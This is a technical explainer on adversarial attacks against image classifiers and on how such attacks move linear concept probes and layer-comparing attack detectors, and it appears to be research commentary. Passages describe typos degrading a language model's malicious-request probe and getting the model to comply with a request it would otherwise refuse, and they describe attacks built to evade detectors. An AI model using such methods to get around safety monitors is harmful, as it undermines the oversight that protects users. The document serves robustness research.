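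Using scores instead of the cross-entropy loss makes a workable $c$ easier to find. In one set of measurements, the cross-entropy gradient was about half a million times larger near the boundary than at the original photograph, so a $c$ large enough to start changing the image was far too large once the image got there. The attack also avoids clipping by writing each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and varying $u$ freely.

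Carlini and Wagner's attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with an average L2 norm of 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Later tests cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 gap. Rony and colleagues trained a network of the same design and measured 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.18 for DeepFool. In their ImageNet tests, DeepFool had the smaller average. They used the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool, whereas Carlini and Wagner had written their own. This difference in code could explain the conflicting results, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the networks were not identical. The explanation would fit with the results of a later study. *AttackBench* compared more than 100 implementations of attacks and found that only a very few beat the rest.

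### Reaching similar distances in far fewer steps

Most of the cost comes from searching for $c$, and no shortcut around the search is obvious. When Rony and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, the best value ranged from about 0.0005 to 32, depending on the image. Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), removes the constant. It stores the length of the perturbation as a separate number, $\epsilon$, which starts at 1. Each step works as follows:

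- Move the perturbation a little way along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which changes its direction.
- Cut $\epsilon$ by 5% if the previous image already had a wrong label, and raise it by 5% if not.
- Rescale the perturbation to length $\epsilon$.

Once the image is crossing back and forth over the boundary, a rise and a cut together multiply $\epsilon$ by 0.9975, so the perturbation slowly shrinks. The 5% figure is based on the number of steps. A hundred cuts in a row reduce $\epsilon$ from 1 to about 0.006, roughly equivalent to changing one pixel value by one and a half brightness levels, which is close to the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

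With 100 steps on MNIST, this attack found perturbations with an average norm of 1.46. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 1.40 but computed 54,007 gradients per image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this attack took less than 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's took more than 35 hours and produced larger perturbations on average.

Rescaling to an exact length works well for L2 but badly for other norms. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, therefore project the perturbation back only when it is too long. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm, handles L2 and L-infinity as well as L0, the number of values changed, and L1, the sum of the sizes of the changes. It also replaces the fixed 5% with an estimate. Until it finds a first wrong label, it sets

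$$\epsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m(x + \delta)}{\|\nabla_x m(x + \delta)\|_q}$$

where $m$ is the margin. The fraction is DeepFool's guess at the remaining distance. For L2, $q$ is also 2. For L-infinity, $q$ is 1, by the same linear argument that led to the fast gradient sign method. After the first success, $\epsilon$ shrinks while the label is wrong and grows when it is right, by a fraction that fades over the run.

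On many networks, Fast Minimum-Norm came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 queries. Its advantage over competing attacks was largest for L1. On a defended CIFAR-10 network, its median L1 perturbation was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best competing attack. For L2 on the same network, the figures were 0.61 and 0.63. However, a few dozen steps are not always enough. In later tests on a heavily defended digit network, the attack fooled the network on 89% of the images with 1,000 steps but only 68% with 100.

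Those tests come from *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), which examines why the original method misses the nearest point. The smallest perturbation ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, another point on the boundary would be closer to the original image.

DeepFool's perturbations often go past the decision boundary, and their direction is even less accurate than their length. Many still changed the label after the experimenters had shortened them by several per cent. The cosine of the angle between a perturbation and the line perpendicular to the boundary should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 for a small network and only 0.14 (about 82 degrees) for ResNet-18.

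SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, at an image $\tilde{x}$. It then computes the boundary's perpendicular direction $w$ at that image and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x) \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

Suppose the original image is at $(0, 0)$, DeepFool ends at $(3, 4)$, and the boundary there is horizontal, so that $w = (0, 1)$. The correction moves the image to $(0, 4)$ and reduces the perturbation's length from 5 to 4. This is the nearest point if the boundary is flat. If the boundary curves, the corrected image may regain its old label, and DeepFool then resumes from there. On ResNet-18, the average cosine rose from 0.14 to 0.72, still well short of 1.

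Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks on undefended networks. The table gives the median L2 norm and the average number of gradient computations per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: norm | CIFAR-10: gradients | ImageNet: norm | ImageNet: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| Decoupled direction and norm | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
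| Fast Minimum-Norm | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced SuperDeepFool, and SuperDeepFool's lead over Fast Minimum-Norm is small. But DeepFool's distances are about three times SuperDeepFool's on both networks, which is a large error for a method meant to measure robustness.

*MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, measures the size of each change by dividing it by the measurement uncertainty of the altered value, so a large change to a poorly measured quantity can count as small. Its search takes more computing time than many other attacks.

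### Why the distance is only an upper bound

If an attack changes the label with a perturbation of length 0.3, the smallest perturbation that does so is no longer than 0.3 and may well be shorter. All of these attacks follow gradients, so they can stop at a local minimum even when a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner describe two ways of evaluating robustness: an attack gives an upper bound, while a lower bound requires a proof that no smaller perturbation works.

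For very small networks, it is possible to prove how close the nearest adversarial example is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none. By narrowing the distance step by step, they found the true minimum to within 0.001. Their digit classifier had fewer than 100 hidden units, but the program still finished only 38 of 90 searches under the L-infinity norm. On those 38, Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038.

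The attack's average error was about 12%, but the errors on the small digit network varied a great deal. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's answer. This variation makes the error hard to correct for. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) points out that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, since one could correct for it. Restarting from random nearby points did not help much, because the gradient often led away from the nearest adversarial example at the very start.

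Nobody can run this check on a full-sized image network. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on the gap between a single DeepFool step and the true distance, based on how sharply the classifier curves nearby. The bound assumes that the gradient stays well away from zero there, which is often false for defended networks.

Overestimated distances can badly distort a comparison between networks. Rony and colleagues tested a digit network that Mądry's group had trained to resist attacks. At an L2 budget of 1.5, its accuracy was 93% under DeepFool, 70% under their own attack, and 67% when they took the smallest perturbation that any of three attacks found for each image. For an undefended network, accuracy was 82% under DeepFool and 41% under the three attacks combined. DeepFool alone therefore rated the undefended network well above the defended network's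 combined figure of 67%.

Defensive distillation, a method of training a network to resist attacks, is the best-known defence to fail against this kind of attack. It had reportedly cut attack success rates from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that it mostly made the gradients vanish, and their attack succeeded on every image. Adversarial examples still existed, at an average distance of 0.36 for the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17 without the defence.

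The sensible response is to run several different attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this by dividing a fixed number of queries among attacks that include Fast Minimum-Norm and a new smallest-perturbation version of Auto-PGD. With 12,000 queries per image, their combinations came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known distances on 12 of 13 test networks for L2 and 10 of 13 for L-infinity. Rankings also depended heavily on the budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defended networks moved by at least five places as the L2 budget varied. The best known distances are only the smallest that any attack in the pool found, so a future attack could lower them.

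An adversarial example proves that the network can fail at that distance from the original input, but a failed search does not rule out adversarial examples at the same distance or closer.

The same caution applies to comparisons between a network and a probe. Suppose the nearest misclassified image that an attack finds is 0.3 away from the original, and the nearest image it finds that flips the "striped" probe is 0.6 away. Both distances are upper bounds, so the probe may look twice as hard to fool only because the attack searched less effectively against it. The comparison is more convincing if several attacks, each run for the same number of steps against both targets, find a similar gap.

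## What a label-changing perturbation does to a linear probe

Two gradients predict how much a small perturbation will change the probe's score, even though an attack on the label doesn't use the probe. Let $f$ be the margin and $p = v \cdot \phi(x) + b$ the probe's score before the sigmoid, which is positive when the probe detects its concept. Let $g$ and $q$ be the gradients of $f$ and $p$ with respect to the pixel values.

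### How far the probe moves

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by about $g \cdot \delta$ and the probe's score by about $q \cdot \delta$. The smallest L2 perturbation that removes the margin is DeepFool's step, $-f g / \|g\|_2^2$, and it changes the probe's score by

$$\Delta p \approx -f\,\frac{q \cdot g}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

A sign attack that moves every pixel value by a total of $\alpha$ changes it by

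$$\Delta p \approx -\alpha\, q \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

If $q$ and $g$ point in similar directions, the L2 attack lowers the probe's score along with the margin. If they are at right angles, the score doesn't change. If they point in opposite directions, an attack on "zebra" raises the "striped" score.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same kind of formula for two classifiers to explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. They compared the effect of such an attack on the second model with the effect of a direct attack of the same L2 length. The ratio of the two effects is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. Replacing the second classifier with a concept probe extends their argument beyond what the paper shows. A cosine of 0.5 would then mean that the attack on the label moves the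 probe's score half as far as a direct attack on the probe.

Even a small cosine can matter. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05 is about nineteen times what chance would give.

The experiment therefore measures how far the probe and the classifier depend on the same input directions, which is not quite the same as whether the classifier uses the concept. Suppose a layer computes the activations $z_1 = a$ and $z_2 = a + b$ from two pixel values, $a$ and $b$. The label depends only on $z_2$ and the probe only on $z_1$. TCAV, which uses gradients at the layer, would therefore give the concept a sensitivity of zero. But an attack on the label lowers $a$, which also lowers the probe's score.

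*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same product $q \cdot g$ to measure how important a concept is to a label, but divides it by $\|q\|_2^2$ instead of $\|g\|_2^2$. The result estimates how much the label's score changes per unit of the concept, while the attack formula gives the change in the concept per unit of margin. The two can differ a lot in size, although both are zero when the gradients are at right angles.

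This assumes that the gradients stay roughly constant, which is doubtful over a long attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the gradients of pairs of networks during an iterative sign attack and found that the two gradients could grow increasingly different after some initial steps. A probe shares its lower layers with the classifier, so their gradients may diverge less. It is safer to recompute both gradients at every step and add up the predicted changes. If the total is close to the observed change, the first-order account is good enough for that image.

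### Two probes on one classifier

Suppose a classifier has two input values, $a$ and $b$, and its margin is $f = 2a + b - 1$. At the original input, $(1, 1)$, the margin is 2. Probe A has the score $a - 0.5$ and probe B has the score $-a + 2b - 0.5$. Both scores are 0.5 at this input, so both probes detect their concepts.

The margin's gradient is $(2, 1)$. At the nearest point on the boundary, $(0.2, 0.6)$, A has fallen to −0.3. The attack leaves B at 0.5 because B's gradient, $(-1, 2)$, is perpendicular to the margin's.

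A sign attack with steps of 0.25 lowers both values equally, and gives a very different result:

| Input | Margin | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearest boundary point, (0.2, 0.6) | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sign attack at the first wrong label, step 3, (0.25, 0.25) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sign attack after 8 steps, (−1, −1) | −4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With the same classifier and probe, a researcher could reach three different conclusions about B's concept, depending on the attack and when it stops. One who used the L2 attack would report that the concept survived. One who stopped the sign attack at the first wrong label would find B just on the negative side, with a reading of 0.44 after the sigmoid, and might call the result borderline. After eight steps of the sign attack, the reading is 0.18 and the concept seems to be gone.

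B falls because the sign attack lowers $b$ as much as $a$, although the margin depends twice as strongly on $a$, and B depends mostly on $b$. Overshooting the boundary doesn't explain the fall. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give an L-infinity version of DeepFool, which here moves both values by $f / \|g\|_1 = 2/3$ and ends exactly on the boundary, where B is already at −0.17. This perturbation is only about 5% longer in L2 than the shortest one, yet it changes B's sign.

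The sign attack also doesn't distinguish the two probes, even though the margin doesn't depend on B's direction. It lowers both scores by 0.25 at every step, so they stay equal however long it runs.

There is some evidence from real networks that the choice of attack matters in this way. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which made the smallest perturbations of the attacks compared, also changed the fewest concepts in every network. Demontis and colleagues chose attacks designed to cause confident errors because these transfer better to other models, and one would expect them to move probes further for the same reason.

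### Four explanations for a reading

Suppose again that an attack makes a network mislabel a zebra. A probe's output may change or stay the same, and each outcome has two quite different explanations.

| "Striped" reading | Explanation | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The representation of the concept changed | The later layers no longer receive "striped", so the label becomes "horse" |
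| Changes | The probe changed, but the representation that the model uses did not | The attack disturbed activations that affect the probe and not the label |
| Holds | The concept played no part in the error | The new label is another striped animal |
| Holds | The probe reads something else | The probe detects grass, which the attack left alone |

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) gives a good example of a probe's output changing while the model's understanding largely doesn't. The paper's linear probe detects malicious requests from the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of a user's message. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious requests in clean text. It caught 85.4% after about three ordinary typing slips were added per message, such as a neighbouring key or a wrong full stop. A language model acting as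 judge found that the altered message preserved the user's intent in 94.6% of pairs.

A typo rotated the activations at the affected token (a word or part of one) by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and read the probe at the end of it, the loss shrank from 12 percentage points to 0.6, so the information was evidently still in the network a few tokens later.

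The rotation angle $\theta$ also limits how much a linear probe's score can change. The activations' length $R$ barely changes, so the score of a probe with weight vector $v$ can change by at most $\|v\|_2 \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2)$. A rotation of 30 degrees allows about three times the change that 10 degrees does. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activations at the probe's position by 26 degrees, which is 76% of the typical angle between two unrelated prompts.

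These typos were not chosen by an attack, and they sometimes affected the model. With typos in every second word, it complied with a malicious request it would otherwise have refused. But the case shows that a large change in a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of an equally large change in what the model understood.

A probe output that stays steady under attack is no easier to interpret than one that changes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary "horse" probe, collected pictures without horses that it wrongly marked as positive, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. They repeated this for 148 concepts. Although the second probes had never seen a positive example of their concept, they identified it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas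 the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of what an ordinary probe detects therefore seems to be things that merely accompany its concept. If an attack doesn't change those things, the probe's output will stay steady whatever happens to the concept.

Even an accurate probe can miss the change. Bai and colleagues point out that if a layer holds redundant information, the label and the concept may rely on different parts of it. A network might represent stripes twice, with the label using one copy and the probe the other. An attack that destroys the copy the label uses would leave the probe's "striped" reading high, even though losing that stripe information caused the error.

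### Controls that separate the explanations

If random noise of the same size as the attack moves the probe as far as the attack does, the probe is fragile and its response to the attack means little. A smaller response to noise is much less informative, because most probes will show it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that random noise generally has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label, where $n$ is the number of input values. Roughly the same holds for a deep network if its boundary doesn't curve too much. For 150,528 values the factor is about 388, so almost any probe will move less under noise than under the attack.

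Fawzi and colleagues also studied attacks that search for the worst perturbation within a random subspace. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the image, the perturbation that changes the label needs to be only about ten times as large as the smallest unrestricted perturbation that does so. This would be a more demanding control than purely random noise. For a sign attack, a simple matched control keeps the size of each pixel's change and randomizes its sign, which preserves both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

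In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to text. They used gradients to choose replacement tokens that raised a language model's prediction error. As a control for each replacement, they put a random token at the same position. In GPT-2, the chosen tokens disrupted both the output and the internal representations more than the random ones, so the number and position of the edits could not account for the difference.

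If an attack lowers the "striped" probe's score by two points and the "wooden" and "metallic" scores by just as much, it has probably disturbed the layer in general. Probes have different scales, so an experimenter should divide each change by the spread of that probe's scores on ordinary images. The other concepts also have to be unrelated to the target concept. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", for example, have a cosine of 0.44, so a movement along one changes the other probe's score 44% as much.

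Training a separate probe at each layer shows where the readings begin to change. If an early probe's reading drops sharply while later ones barely change, the later layers probably still have the information, much as in the typing experiment. But a concept may be hard to detect at some layers even without an attack. Konz and colleagues found that a "snake" probe became more accurate with depth, while a probe for boundaries between fine and coarse texture did best in the middle of the network. An early "snake" probe's reading could stay steady because the probe never detected snakes, so the results for each layer should include its probe's held-out accuracy.

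**An intervention on the activations.** This control tests whether the change in the concept direction contributed to the wrong label. The experimenter takes the activations of the attacked image, $z_{\text{adv}}$, and restores only the probe's original score:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{adv}} + \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\text{adv}})}{\|v\|_2^2}\, v$$

The later layers then run on $z_{\text{new}}$. Chan and colleagues did something similar with whole components of GPT-2, copying a component's activations from the clean run into the perturbed one. They measured the result as a percentage recovery, where $O$ is any measure of the output:

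$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100$$

In the two-probe example, we can treat $a$ and $b$ as the activations and the margin as $O$. At the first wrong label of the sign attack, A and B both score −0.25. Restoring A's score raises the margin from −0.25 to 1.25, a recovery of 67%, and the original label returns. Restoring B's score leaves the margin at −0.25. Restoration therefore shows that only A's change contributed to the error, even though both probes had the same score.

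Recovering the label doesn't prove that the direction represents the named concept, since restoring a direction for "grass" might also bring back the label "zebra". The altered activations may also be impossible for any image to produce. *APEX* (2026), a method that perturbs hidden activations directly, treats the ability to reach such activations as an advantage over perturbing inputs. For a study of attacked images it is also a risk, because the later layers may respond to them in ways they never would to a real input.

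Attacking the probe directly with the same budget shows how far its output could have moved. In the example, three sign steps aimed at the probes would lower A by 0.75 and B by 2.25. The attack on the label lowered both by 0.75, which is the most possible for A but only a third of what was possible for B. If a probe holds during an attack on the label but a direct attack flips it easily, its stability came from the direction of the perturbation and is little evidence of robustness. The attack may even have been designed to avoid affecting the probe. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), for example, uses an attack that avoids changing concept predictions.

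It is better to attack probes one at a time, because a joint attack could make all of them look more robust than they are. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) studied networks with several outputs on shared layers, which are much like a set of probes. When an attack targets all the outputs at once, their gradients partly cancel. With $M$ independent outputs, the network's vulnerability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a joint attack on sixteen unrelated probes would be only about a quarter as effective as an attack on one.

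## A lemon turned into a tomato: probes read at every step of an attack

Poupart and colleagues attacked an image classifier and read concept probes at several of its layers after every step. They published the results in June 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and called them preliminary and qualitative. They wanted to know whether attacks add features that a person would recognise or instead exploit patterns that mean nothing to people, a long-running dispute about adversarial examples.

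### The classifier and its probes

The classifier used the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The group's *mulsi* project page on Hugging Face lists a version that cuts each image into patches 32 pixels wide. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and passes the tokens through 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses this token to choose a label.

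The photographs show 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables and came from Kaggle, a site that hosts public datasets. The group removed duplicates and pictures that appeared in both the training and test sets, which left about 2,579 training images and 336 test images. Two annotators marked the colour, shape and background concepts in each image, and their disagreements were then resolved. The saved probes in Hugging Face's *fruit-vegetable-probes* cover 19 concepts, including "sphere", "ovaloid", "yellow", "pulp" and "soil".

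The group trained a separate logistic regression probe for each concept at each layer. They used all of an image's tokens, expecting the network to mix information between patches so that simple concepts would look similar in every token. That is doubtful for the earliest layers. A single patch can be yellow but not spherical, and at layer 0 the patches have had little chance to exchange information. Consistent with this, the probes detected "red" and "yellow" about equally well at every layer, but detected "stem" and "sphere" better in later ones.

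The attack was an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which the post writes as

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\bigl\{x_n + \epsilon\,\text{sign}[\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y)]\bigr\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\Pi$ keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. The same $\epsilon$, set to 3, is both the step size and the limit on the total change. Read literally, the formula makes the first step reach that limit, and after that each value's total change can only be −3, 0 or 3. The formula also describes an untargeted attack, but the experiments used attacks targeted at a chosen wrong label.

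The post doesn't give a unit for $\epsilon$. If it is measured in brightness levels out of 255, a value of 3 is a normal, nearly invisible perturbation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 3 could turn any pixel fully black or fully white. Brightness levels are much more likely, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the group's published code.

### What happened to the readings

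The post follows three attacks:

| Attack | Concept | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon to tomato | Ovaloid | Not stated | Not stated | Fades |
| Lemon to tomato | Sphere | Unchanged | Unchanged | Appears |
| Lemon to banana | Yellow | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tomato to lemon | Sphere | Not stated | Not stated | Disappears |

The attack changed the network's label from lemon to tomato within a few steps. At layer 11, the "ovaloid" reading fell gradually during the attack and the "sphere" reading rose, as one would expect if the network had come to represent a tomato. When an attack changed the label to banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the "yellow" reading didn't change, so at least in that case the attack didn't simply scramble everything at the last layer.

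Poupart and colleagues concluded that attacks change concept probes only in the later layers. A few image pairs are weak evidence for that conclusion. In their post, they don't report how many images behaved this way or include a control with random noise of the same size.

The choice of concepts also leaves a gap in the evidence. Of the concepts followed during the attacks, the post shows only "yellow" to be readable at every layer, and the attack in which it was followed had no reason to change it. The "sphere" probes at layers 0 and 6 may have stayed still because they detected spheres poorly to begin with. A better test was available in the same data, since turning a lemon into a tomato should lower "yellow" and raise "red", and both colours have working probes at layer 0. If those early probes had stayed the same while the late ones switched, the claim about later layers would be much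 stronger.

An older experiment suggests that early colour readings do sometimes change. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked at single units of the network ResNet-152 instead of trained probes. They matched a unit to a concept if the areas where it was active overlapped with the areas annotators had marked for that concept. When an attack changed the network's label from airliner to seashore, a "blue" unit kept responding, presumably because sky and sea are both blue, while "airplane" weakened and "beach" strengthened in a late layer. But when an attack changed the label from table lamp to couch, an "orange" unit in an early layer responded less. These two examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how common early changes are.

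A layer can also change while a probe's reading stays steady. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, measured activations at layer 6 of a similar CLIP model along one chosen direction. The readings for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images overlapped heavily. They then edited the layer's weights so that the average shift caused by attacks would produce a large response in that direction, and the two groups separated. The attacks had therefore changed the activations at layer 6 in a way that the original reading missed. A "sphere" probe could miss a change in the same way.

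### Does "sphere" mean "tomato"?

The classifier takes its input from the end of the encoder, so a successful attack has to change something there. It is less clear whether the "sphere" probe responded to a change in the represented shape or to the change of label.

In a collection of fruit and vegetables, the label largely determines the concepts. If nearly every tomato counts as a sphere and nearly every lemon as an ovaloid, a probe for spheres can score well by recognising the kinds of fruit that are usually round, rather than the shape itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this confusion in ordinary concept probes.

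Poupart and colleagues say they are not fully confident that the probes measure the intended concepts, and note that "pulp" is mostly equivalent to "orange or lemon" in their data. They also suspect that the late appearance of "sphere" could be an artefact of the labelling. Training probes only on early layers, or on all layers at once, did not improve the results of their checks.

If the "sphere" probe mostly detects tomatoes, the lemon-to-tomato result does little more than repeat the label change. It would then be little evidence about whether attacks add recognisable features, since the probe would respond to a new label however the attack had produced it. Training a "sphere" probe without any tomatoes and repeating the attack would test this. If the reading still rose, the network would have moved towards something that tomatoes share with other round produce. Photographs of sliced tomatoes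 would also help, because they are still labelled "tomato" but no longer show a sphere.

### Catching an attack by comparing layers

Poupart and colleagues suggest that a disagreement between early and late probes could reveal an attack. They describe two suspicious patterns:

- "Genesis out of thin air": a concept reads 0 at layer 0 and 1 at layer 11, as if the attack had added it.
- "Appear and disappear": a concept starts low, rises in the middle layers and is low again at layer 11, as if the attack had suppressed it.

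Their example of the second pattern is a CLS token reading of about 0.2 at layer 0, 0.35 at layer 4, 0.8 at layer 8 and 0.0 at layer 10. They give no formula or threshold and ask readers for feedback on the method.

The first pattern can cause false alarms. Since "sphere" is hard to detect in early layers and easier in later ones, an ordinary photograph of a tomato could go from a low reading to a high one with no attack at all. The paper acknowledges this and says the method would be fair only for simple concepts already present in the early layers. Colours fit that description, but the one colour tracked didn't change. Checking many concepts also makes false alarms more frequent. If the check on each of 19 concepts wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, and the errors were independent, the detector would flag about 17% of clean images.

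Unfamiliar photographs could cause the same disagreement. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tested linear probes on pretrained vision transformers, the family that CLIP's encoder belongs to. When the test images differed from the pretraining data, probes on the final layers degraded more than probes on intermediate layers. A detector that compares the two sets of probes might react to an unusual camera or background.

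The second pattern can also have a harmless cause, because later layers may correct a disturbance. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, attacked 200 photographs to make a vision-language model describe them as "A coconut." They used the activations at successive layers to rank "coconut" among all the words the model could produce. In a sample of 50 images that resisted the attack, the word had moved up by an average of 3,619 places when the image reached the model's language part. By the last layer it was 1,580 places lower than for the clean images. The concept appeared and then disappeared because the attack was failing. Another measurement in the paper gives the same rank for all 200 images, clean or attacked. The paper attributes this to the model's architecture, but a mistake in the measurement seems at least as likely, so I would not rely on the exact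 figures.

### Later detectors, and attackers who know about them

The group does not seem to have published a fuller paper or a replication. Its Hugging Face page lists no models or datasets updated after June 2024, and the later papers on it are about other subjects. Other researchers have since built detectors that compare layers, but most of these do not use named concepts.

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations of the training images for each label at each layer, then measured how closely a new image followed any label's path through the network. An attacked image tends to start near its correct label and end near a wrong one, so it follows no path well. On CIFAR-10, this method caught 80% of attacked images. The middle layers also kept some information about the correct label. A vote among three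 of them raised accuracy under attack from 5% to 44%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 83%. The gain under attack supports the idea that early and late layers can disagree in a useful way.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests the general idea most thoroughly. They trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct each intermediate layer from the last layer. The reconstruction errors are large when an image's layers don't fit together in the usual way. They combined these errors with a second score for how easily slight transformations of the image change the output.

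Yun and colleagues also included the control that the fruit experiment lacks, comparing attacks with random crops, flips and noise. They used these harmless changes to set a limit on the size of jumps between consecutive layers. Attacks exceeded the limit 87.5% of the time and harmless changes 3.6% of the time. On average, a single jump accounted for 70% of the total growth under attack. Sudden disagreement between layers therefore looks like a real sign of an attack, but these results don't show that the jump comes late or involves a human concept.

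Two papers from 2026 also argue against relying on one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* averages its detection score over several layers, on the hypothesis that pixel noise disrupts mainly early features and other attacks show up deeper. *NeuroTrace* uses a graph to represent how information passes through the network, and its detectors also worked on other types of attack.

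Unlike these methods, concept probes require someone to label the concepts first. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) avoids this step by comparing CLIP's final representation of an image with a fixed set of text prompts. A small classifier then checks the similarities for unusual patterns. This method keeps some connection to human concepts, but it can't show where in the network a concept changed.

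An attacker who knows about a detector can add evading it to the attack's goal. Such an attack on Yun and colleagues' detector, which was set to flag about 5% of clean images, fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. When they paired the detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks, the success rate fell to about 7%. The attack's two goals conflicted, since the gradient for causing an error and the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score pointed in largely opposite directions, with a median cosine of −0.76.

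Whether an attacker would face the same conflict with concept probes depends on what the probes detect. To hide the lemon's change, the attack would have to keep the "sphere" reading low at layer 11 while producing the label "tomato". If the probe partly detects tomatoes, these aims conflict and the attack becomes harder. If it detects only shape, its gradient may be almost perpendicular to the label's, and the attacker could easily hold the reading steady. A probe that confuses its concept with the label could therefore be better at detecting attacks than an accurate one, though it would be a worse guide to what the network represents.

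## Forty-two thousand attacked images: how attacks rearrange concepts inside image networks

The fruit experiment followed a few images through one network. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, also from 2024, covers far more images and networks and uses no trained probes. In it, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the activations, then compared the patterns before and after an attack.

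The experiments used five networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50. All five are convolutional, which means each layer slides small filters over the image and outputs one activation per filter at each grid position. The photographs came from eight ImageNet labels (taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana), with 50 per label.

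For each of five networks, Mikriukov and colleagues attacked every photograph towards each of the seven other labels, using three attacks (BIM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's). With 56 pairs of original and target labels and 50 photographs per pair, this gives 42,000 attacked images. They all come from the same 400 photographs, so they are less varied than 42,000 separate photographs would be. The experiment also included 400 images with an adversarial patch, a visible sticker-like picture that pushes networks towards one label, here "banana", although 50 of those photographs already showed bananas.

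### Finding concepts without labels

At the layer studied in ResNet50, each grid position has a list of 2,048 activations, one per filter. Suppose we stack the lists from every position in every image as the rows of a table $A$. Matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes as close to $A$ as possible:

$$\min_{W, M} \|A - WM\|$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction in activation space, which the paper calls a concept, and $W$ gives the amount of each concept at each position. For example, if a layer has three filters and the method finds the concepts $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$, a position with activations $(3, 4, 3)$ contains the first concept in amount 3 and the second in amount 2. Plotting one concept's amounts over the grid shows which part of the photograph activates it.

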